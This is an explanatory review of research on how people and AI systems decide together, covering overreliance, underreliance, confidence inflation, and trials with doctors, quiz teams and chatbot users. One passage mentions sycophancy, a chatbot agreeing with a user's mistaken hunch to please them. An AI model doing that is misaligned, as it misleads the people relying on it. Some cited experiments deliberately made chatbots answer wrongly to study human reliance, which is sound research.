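# How human-AI decision loops fail: confident error, experts who override correct advice, and confidence that rises without accuracy

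## How a person and an AI system can decide worse together

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system offers a judgment and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, a security screener sees a flag on a suitcase, or a patient asks a chatbot what a rash might be. The case for this arrangement is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each should catch some of the other's. Psychologists have studied how people use automated advice since at least the 1990s, and the record is mixed. The pair often does worse than the system would have done alone, and sometimes worse than the person would have done alone.

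In a small trial in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors had only their usual reference tools. The other half could also use GPT-4, the OpenAI language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the whole chain of reasoning: the candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final answer and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers ran the cases through GPT-4 with no doctor involved, its median score was 92%.

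The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4. The researchers had refined the model's prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own. Clinicians had also summarized each patient's case beforehand, which is a good part of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as a case for diagnosis without doctors, which seems right. They also suggest that prompting may explain some of the gap, but this isn't very reassuring, since doctors write their own prompts in practice too.

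Doctors working with AI have done better in later trials. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the earlier trial's cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but customized GPT-4 to produce its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and set out where the two disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the model gave its assessment first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the model's opinion, not from a separate control group. GPT-4 alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both), which was not significantly different from either pairing. The better workflow closed most of the gap that the earlier trial found between doctors using the model and the model alone, but the pairs still did not outscore the model.

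Other trials compare doctors working with and without AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 62.3% of the time without an AI assistant and 74.6% with one. But the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

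So GPT-4 and its successors help doctors more often than the first trial suggested. Whether doctors using the model do better than the model alone is a separate question.

### Four outcomes and three failures

In a decision loop, a person and an AI system exchange judgments one or more times before the person decides. In the simplest loop, the system makes a recommendation and the person accepts or overrides it. Because the recommendation can be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

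| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| System wrong | Overreliance | Correct override |

Overreliance, the older worry, is hardest to avoid when the system makes a confident error, meaning a wrong output with no sign, or too little, that it may be wrong. Much of overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence for it warrants. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, credits the term to a 1996 book chapter by Mosier and Skitka. In early studies that gave people faulty aids, experienced pilots in simulators made dangerous decisions and radiologists missed cancers.

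Automation neglect, the tendency to give a system's recommendation too little weight, is a form of underreliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced a related term, algorithm aversion, in 2015 for people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms them. The essay in In-Mind argues that underreliance is now the bigger problem, because in many tasks the system now outperforms the expert who overrules it. Its examples include baggage screening, face matching and spotting fake reviews. Other examples come from radiologists and bail judges.

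In the third failure, a person becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. This can happen in all four cells of the table. Suppose someone has a mistaken hunch and a chatbot agrees with it. The chatbot may do this out of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. The person's decision may not change, but they hold it more firmly, and the harm comes later, when they skip a check or dismiss a correction.

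The table also ignores what the person thought before the advice arrived, so someone who would have made the same mistake unaided is still counted in the overreliance cell. Cusacovich and colleagues could estimate how often this happens because their assistant kept generating suggestions even when doctors could not see them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion submitted a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The assistant's influence therefore explains at most the 17-point difference, and with so few doctors even that was not statistically significant.

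For this reason, most of the recent experiments record a first answer, show the advice, and then record a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over- and underreliance objectively and found this two-step design in 20 of them. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so there is much less evidence about experts.

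### Worse than what

Researchers compare the performance of a person and an AI system working together with four baselines: the person alone, the system alone, whichever of the two is better, and the best possible combination, in which the person always picks the right answer if either side has it. No pair should be expected to reach the last baseline, which is useful mainly for measuring how much a pair could gain by working together.

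Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of the person, the system and the pair. They call it augmentation when the pair outperforms the person alone, and synergy when it outperforms both the person and the system alone. They measured these differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did much better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the stronger of the person and the system (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

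That average combines gains and losses. When the person was the stronger partner, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the system was stronger, the pair did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). There were losses on tasks where people chose among fixed options. Tasks where people created something showed a gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In the newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that pairs using generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35). They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the 2024 analysis. Their result makes it harder to believe that the losses may have been fading with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction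 among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

The size of the second estimate is only modestly reliable. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans audited 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out statistical outliers shrinks the effect to −0.20. The estimate also rests on 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI system by itself. That omission makes it easier to report that collaboration works. Still, both estimates have the same sign, and they come from nearly separate bodies of evidence.

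A better objection is that people have little chance of working out when to overrule a system if they never learn when it fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that did tell them showed somewhat higher synergy, although the evidence is tentative.

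Vaccaro and colleagues note that in bail decisions or radiology, a rare error can be extremely harmful. In such settings, a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the disastrous errors may be well worth having.

### The arithmetic

Algebra shows how a person and an AI system can be less accurate together than either is alone. Suppose the person alone is right with probability h, the system alone is right with probability a, and their errors are independent.

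In a share ha of cases both are right. In a share (1 − h)a the person starts out wrong and the system offers a correction; let r be the share of these corrections that the person accepts. In a share h(1 − a) the person starts out right and the system offers bad advice; let s be the share of bad advice that the person resists. In the rest, both are wrong. Then:

team accuracy = ha + (1 − h)ar + h(1 − a)s

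Raees and Papangelis describe measures that match r and s under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

If a person is right 70% of the time, a system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 59.5% of cases and both are wrong in 4.5%. The system could correct the person in 25.5% of cases and mislead them in 10.5%.

| r | s | Team accuracy | How the person behaves |
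|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70.0% | Ignores the system |
| 1 | 0 | 85.0% | Always follows the system |
| 1 | 1 | 95.5% | Resolves every disagreement correctly |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 81.1% | Resolves 60% of disagreements correctly |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 68.8% | Mostly refuses good advice and takes bad |

With r and s both at 0.6, the person sorts good advice from bad better than chance and gains 11 points over working alone. They would still have done better by copying the system's answer every time. To beat the system with equal r and s, they would need to get about 71% of disagreements right.

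It takes more for the pair to do worse than the person alone. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give 77.5% accuracy, halfway between the person's and the system's. Accuracy falls to 68.8% if the person follows the system three times as often when it is wrong (60%) as when it is right (20%). With these accuracies, the pair does worse than the person whenever that ratio exceeds about 2.4. This could happen if the system's wrong answers were more persuasive than its right ones. If the system is less accurate than the person, a much lower ratio is enough.

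The formula also suggests that better systems make the person's job harder, because the person has more chances to miss a correction and fewer errors to catch. If a rises to 95% and h stays at 70%, a person who resists every piece of bad advice must still accept about 88% of the corrections to match the system, up from about 59%.

This fits the split in the 2024 analysis, though it probably isn't the whole explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same setup and the same system accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Applying the formula to those figures with r equal to s gives estimates that people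 resolved about 60% of disagreements correctly on the reviews and about 86% on the birds. These values are only illustrative because participants saw the system's prediction with each item and so gave no first answer.

The model treats r and s as fixed, although they vary from case to case. It assumes that the person keeps the right answer when both sides agree on it, and that the final answer stays wrong when both are wrong. It also assumes that the two sides make errors independently, which is doubtful. Hard cases are often hard for everyone, as suggested by the 38.8% of doctors who matched a wrong suggestion they had never seen. The system may also copy the person. Everett and colleagues told their AI system to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always comply. Shared errors leave fewer disagreements through which one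 side could correct the other, and so lower the best accuracy the pair can reach.

### Each error needs its own denominator

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly all the inputs to the formula in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of two trivia tournaments. In the tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the bonus questions, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

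The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have reached 77.6%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, a synergy that runs against the average in both meta-analyses. The conditions were favorable because question writers had designed the bonus questions so that humans and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses, and the players could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail over several rounds. When the AI teammates disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

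The results also test the formula's assumptions. If the people and their AI teammates had made errors independently, at least one of them would have had the right answer about 87% of the time, but the actual figure was 81.2%. However, discussion led teams to the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither side had it at first.

Gor and colleagues report underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%, each calculated from only some of the questions. Underreliance is how often the team stuck with its first answer when that answer was wrong and at least one AI teammate had produced the right one. Overreliance is how often the team switched when its first answer was right and at least one AI teammate was wrong.

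Anyone who wants to know whether people trust AI too much or too little has to divide each type of error by the number of chances to make it. Over 1,000 decisions in the worked example, the person who is right 70% of the time gets 255 chances to accept a correction from the 85% system and 105 chances to be misled by it. If they mishandle a fifth of each, they make 51 errors of underreliance and 21 of overreliance. Dividing both by 1,000 makes the person appear more than twice as prone to underreliance as to overreliance, although they are equally prone to both. The gap arises because the system was right more often than the person, which gave them more chances to distrust it wrongly.

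Even with the right denominator, the 3.9% underreliance rate can mislead. The formula that Gor and colleagues use counts only teams that kept their answer, so it leaves out a team that swapped its own wrong answer for an AI teammate's wrong answer. The rate also averages over how confident teams were, though they missed only 1.1% of available corrections when they were unsure of their first answer and 16.9% when they were confident and wrong.

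### Measuring confidence

That last comparison depends on what "confident" means, and people use the word for several things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. With perfect calibration, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the share of right answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

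Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana says she is 90% sure of every answer, so her overconfidence gap is 20 points. Ben says 70% for every answer, so his gap is zero and his calibration is perfect, but his confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Carla says 95% on the seven she gets right and 75% on the three she gets wrong. Her average is 89%, which makes her almost as overconfident as Ana, but checking only the answers she rates below 80% would find all three mistakes.

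One common way to score sensitivity is to pair right answers with wrong answers at random and count how often the right one has higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Ana and Ben score 0.5, the same as guessing, and Carla scores 1.

The same measures apply to AI systems, and both the person's and the AI's scores matter when they decide together. Settling a disagreement by going with whoever is more confident works only if their confidence scales are comparable and each is more confident when more likely to be right. These conditions did not hold in the quiz tournaments. When people and AI teammates disagreed, picking the answer by the models' stated confidence did about as well as chance.

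People seem to accept less help when they are more confident, so a loop that inflates their confidence is a problem even when no answer changes. The gap between 1.1% and 16.9% does not prove this, because the questions that teams felt sure about may have differed in other ways. But Gor and colleagues also looked at a small group of cases where one AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other offered the right one. Teams stuck with the wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

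## Ordinary users given a chatbot that answers wrongly

Unlike the players in the quiz tournaments, someone who asks a chatbot a question at home usually has to decide whether to believe a fluent answer without any record of the chatbot's past successes and failures. Two sets of experiments from 2026 put ordinary people in this position with a chatbot that the researchers knew would be wrong either nearly always or about half the time.

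### Six questions about films

Because chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, someone who stops saying "I don't know" once they have one may be better informed rather than too trusting. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by asking about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. People rarely write such details down, so a language model that learned mostly from text tends to make them up. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, did so almost every time. Some participants received its confident answer that Monica, a character in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, is played by Monica Bellucci and drives an Alfa Romeo. In fact, Paola Cortellesi plays her, and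 the car is a Toyota.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. Study 1a compared people who could send each question to the live model with people who had no AI. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, the rate of "I don't know" was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

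Participants in these two studies lost nothing by guessing. Study 2 added a penalty for half its participants, who earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". All participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. For Study 3, the researchers dropped the confidence ratings, which might have nudged people into guessing, and repeated the payment rule on every question. Study 4 was the same except that the model's answer appeared beside every question, whether or not the participant wanted it.

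| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, among people with no money at stake, AI cut right answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 2 points to 66. Wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%, about equally because fewer people said "I don't know" and because fewer answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have abandoned answers they knew or could have reached.

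People seem to have copied nearly all of the chatbot's answers. According to the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 stored answers was correct (the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green), and another, white uniforms with dark blue trim, would earn credit for anyone who typed just "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11%. Participants with AI and no money at stake scored 10%, 11% and 7% in the three studies.

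The average confidence figures apparently include ratings from people who had just written "I don't know", because the researchers asked for a rating after every question. People without AI declined more often, so this could have lowered their average, but it can't explain much of the gap. Even if everyone who declined gave a rating of zero, average confidence in the remaining answers would be about 36 without AI and 77 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence, but these come from different studies. In Study 2, the only one with confidence ratings, people without AI or money at stake said "I don't know" just 17% of the time.

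Putting money at stake helped a little. In Study 2, participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and Study 3 found a similar drop. They also got more answers right, and in Studies 3 and 4 they said "I don't know" somewhat more often. But people with both AI and money at stake always did worse than people with neither. At the average scores in Study 2, a participant would lose about 7 cents under the payment rule without AI and 38 cents with it, but would lose nothing by answering "I don't know" to all six questions. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so the money may have made them more skeptical of the AI or just more willing to use a search engine.

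Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered a different prediction. They expected money to make people say "I don't know" more often, and AI to weaken this effect. None of the three studies showed such weakening, and any effect of money was about the same with and without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence in the answer rose above it. Under the payment rule, answering was better than declining whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate answering was usually the better choice.

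Showing advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, had nearly the same effect as providing it on request. This may be because participants with no money at stake in Study 3 had already asked for the advice on almost nine questions in ten.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

The film experiments had no group whose chatbot was usually right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) varied whether the chatbot was right from one question to the next. Its 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

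Participants with access to AI had a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. When asked about anything else, it behaved normally.

Study 1 tested 359 people in a lab. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25.2 percentage points and a loss of 14.3.

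Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. Shaw and Nave couldn't observe how hard people thought, so they classified cases by the answers people gave. When someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, following it counted as surrender, and giving the right answer instead counted as offloading. Across all the experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer and gave a different wrong one.

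The 73% probably overstates how much thinking people gave up, because many would have made the planted error on their own. In Study 1, people who opened the chat followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Yet wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 14 points, partly because people opened the chat on only about half the puzzles, and partly because people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong anyway.

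Confidence rose too, from 65.3 without a chatbot to 77.0 with one, though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Some of this increase was justified, because people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged across its right and wrong answers, which was 5 points better than people without it. The overconfidence gap still widened from about 20 points to 26, though this was far milder than the result for the film questions. In Study 3, people rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, which is more worrying.

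Participants who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Those who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoy thinking hard, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all puzzles but one, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. Accuracy on that puzzle was 46.9% without a time limit and 32.6% with one. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right, well above what people scored alone with unlimited time. They scored 12.1% when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). But those who rejected the advice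 had less time to find the right answer, and more of them failed to find it.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything it said.

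The improvement was larger than the one that money produced on the film questions. Feedback may account for the difference, but Shaw and Nave always gave it together with money, so their effects can't be separated. The tasks also differ, because someone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can check by adding up the prices, while someone who doubts an answer about a character's hairstyle can't check it by reasoning.

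Telling people to be more skeptical seems to be a poor substitute for feedback after each answer. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes a study by Peters and Scharlau in which participants classified images with advice from an AI whose quality the researchers deliberately lowered as the experiment went on. Encouraging distrust didn't improve participants' performance and tended to worsen it. This may be because a general warning leads people to reject good advice along with bad, whereas feedback gives them some idea of which is which.

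### Was it a mistake to believe the chatbot?

One objection to both sets of experiments is that it's reasonable to defer to a source that is usually right. A driver who follows a navigation app into a closed road hasn't necessarily been foolish. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in an article about the puzzle experiments, says that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw says the issue is calibration, by which he means knowing when AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you.

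Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They relied on their past experience of chatbots, and got no feedback showing that this one was bad at films. If chatbots had answered about three in four of their factual questions correctly in the past, then a confidence of 76 was a fair estimate, and it looked absurd only because of the questions the researchers chose.

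The objection is weaker against the puzzle experiments, where people could check the chatbot's answer with a little arithmetic, and the group with money and feedback could see that it was often wrong. They still followed its wrong answers 58% of the time after opening the chat. Some surely tried to check and couldn't, but it's hard to call all of this sensible reliance on a good source.

Neither set of experiments shows how much harm chatbots do on balance. Experiments that plant errors measure the harm done when the system is wrong, but the net effect also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. The same limit applies to trials that plant errors in advice to doctors.

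Shaw and Nave measured both the help and the harm, so their results allow a rough calculation of the net effect. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, G the gain in accuracy when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. Then:

average change in accuracy = pG − (1 − p)L

The change is zero when p = L / (G + L). With a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, p is 15/40, so the chatbot helps on average when it is right on more than 37.5% of the puzzles. The table gives the same calculation from unrounded figures.

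| | Solved with no chatbot | Solved when chatbot right | Solved when chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Money and feedback improved every score, but they also raised the accuracy the chatbot needed to be worth having (last row). People who were trying harder solved many more puzzles alone, so the chatbot's wrong answers could lower their scores more and its right answers could raise them less. The Study 3 figures without a chatbot come from one puzzle per person, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

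This assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as the chatbot improves, which is unlikely. People who find a chatbot right nine times in ten will probably open it more and check it less, which would make both larger. In the extreme case, someone who copies every answer breaks even when the chatbot matches their own accuracy. For the people in Study 1, that would be 46%, which is higher than 37.5% but still low.

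If the effects did stay constant, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy in Study 1 from about 46% to 67%. Copying its answer every time would give 90%. The main problem would be underreliance, since most of the shortfall would come from people who left the chat closed or rejected a correct answer.

A low break-even point is also less reassuring when errors do serious harm. If being misled does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, the break-even accuracy rises from 37.5% to 150/175, or about 86%. Someone asking about a drug dose may well be in this position, unlike someone asking about a film.

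The same calculation isn't possible for the film experiments, because nobody received mostly right answers. But participants copied almost all of the chatbot's answers, and without AI they got about 28% right, so a chatbot that was right on even a third of the questions would probably have helped them. Marcoccia and colleagues gave the six questions to stronger models in July 2026. By their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got at least three. All three models failed the question about Monica's car. Asked what animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix*, Claude replied that it changes from album to album, which may be the best answer given to that question.

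If participants had used one of these models and believed it just as readily, most would have been more accurate. Participants would also have answered "I don't know" less often, with good reason. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how often people answer "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct.

### Failures that pass without an objection

Estimating the net effect outside the lab requires knowing how often chatbots fail in ordinary use and how often people notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate both from 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, dated April 2023 to May 1, 2024. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each conversation contained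 a failure and whether the user reacted to it.

It found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In another 12% the user visibly reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and in 9% the user caught some problems and missed others. Confident errors that the user doesn't challenge, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, were by themselves more common than failures that users visibly reacted to.

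Users showed no visible reaction in 79% of failures, but that doesn't mean they believed the chatbot. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and objecting would have taken a second. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no visible reaction drops to 50%. The most common type of failure overall was the walkaway, in which the user stops replying. Some of these users were presumably satisfied, but others may have seen that the answer was useless and gone elsewhere, and a chat log doesn't show which.

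The labels are uncertain as well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of judgments about failures in a sample of 10,000 conversations when both worked from the same summary of warning signs that AI models had extracted from each conversation. When they judged the raw conversations, agreement fell to 86%, and it was lower still after correcting for chance. Potts and Sudhof reviewed some conversations by hand while defining the categories, but AI labeled the full set.

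*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, suggests that some users catch many more mistakes than others. An AI model rated how skillfully people used the chatbot in about 27,000 conversations. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. The skilled users also ran into more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks. The comparison is somewhat circular because the model counted critically assessing the chatbot's output as a mark of skill, so users who objected to mistakes were more likely to get a high rating.

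The original conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) write new replies to 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. One of the four was also the judge, which may have improved its own score, but the drop was large for all of them. The researchers report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new replies and so none could object.

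## Professionals who accept wrong AI output

Doctors, teachers and lawyers who use AI in their own fields should be harder to mislead than people who ask a chatbot about something obscure, such as what car a character in an Italian comedy drives. These professionals often know enough to recognize a wrong answer, and they are responsible for what they sign. Many plans for using AI in high-stakes work depend on them to catch its errors.

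### Doctors with errors planted in their advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference tools and, if they wanted, read ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) recommendation on each case.

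Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

For each case, doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Doctors given AI advice with no planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with errors in half their cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference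 of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases where both groups could read the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three cases, or about 23 points per flawed case. Some doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors harmed only the doctors who read them, those doctors lost about 33 points per flawed case.

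Most of the loss seems to have come from the final diagnosis. The scoring scheme on MedPath gave 18 points for the best final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and one for most other items. Assuming one point each for the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis was worth 18 of 30 points and accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the groups. An earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, gave the best final diagnosis only 2 points, which would probably have produced a smaller gap. The heavier weight is defensible, since doctors treat patients for the diagnosis they settle on, but it makes the headline result harder to compare with those of other trials.

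### Why the training didn't prevent it

Everyone in the trial had taken the AI course, so the results can't show whether it helped. They do show that doctors who have learned that language models make mistakes can still miss those mistakes. The course could teach doctors to be critical in general, but to find the three wrong recommendations, they had to work through each case themselves and notice when they disagreed with the model. They had about twelve minutes per case, and a plausible answer was already written out for them.

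Being free to ignore ChatGPT gave doctors little protection, for a similar reason. They had to decide whether to read the advice before they knew if it was good, and the two groups read it about equally often. They probably also wanted help most on the cases they found hardest, where they were least able to tell that the advice was wrong. The registration on MedPath lists other possible causes of automation bias, including time pressure, fatigue and a feeling that the machine shares the responsibility.

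Years of practice seem to help professionals reject wrong AI output more than a short course does, but even very experienced ones often accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Without the wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists would presumably have rated most of those mammograms correctly.

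Doctors may side with an AI even when they have evidence against it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over what they had seen themselves. In one experiment, the treatment had no effect.

### What 44 doctors can show

The Lahore trial was small, but the effect was large. The researchers had planned for 50 doctors, enough by their calculation to detect a difference of 8 points, and even the low end of the confidence interval is slightly above that. So it's unlikely that the doctors who got the flawed advice happened to be worse at diagnosis. Luck may still have affected the size of the gap, since the adjustment changed it from 11.6 points to 14.0.

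The small number of cases is a bigger problem than the small number of doctors. The study measured the effect using only three errors, all written by the researchers, and another three might have been much easier or harder to spot. More doctors would have made the estimate more precise for these errors but wouldn't have shown how persuasive GPT-4o's own mistakes are. As with other planted-error designs, the result also doesn't show how much harm the model does on balance.

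The trial also had no group working without AI. Doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with sound advice, but it is unclear whether they did worse than they would have on their own. The comparison is still useful to a hospital that has already decided to provide a chatbot and wants to know how far its doctors will compensate for the chatbot's mistakes.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

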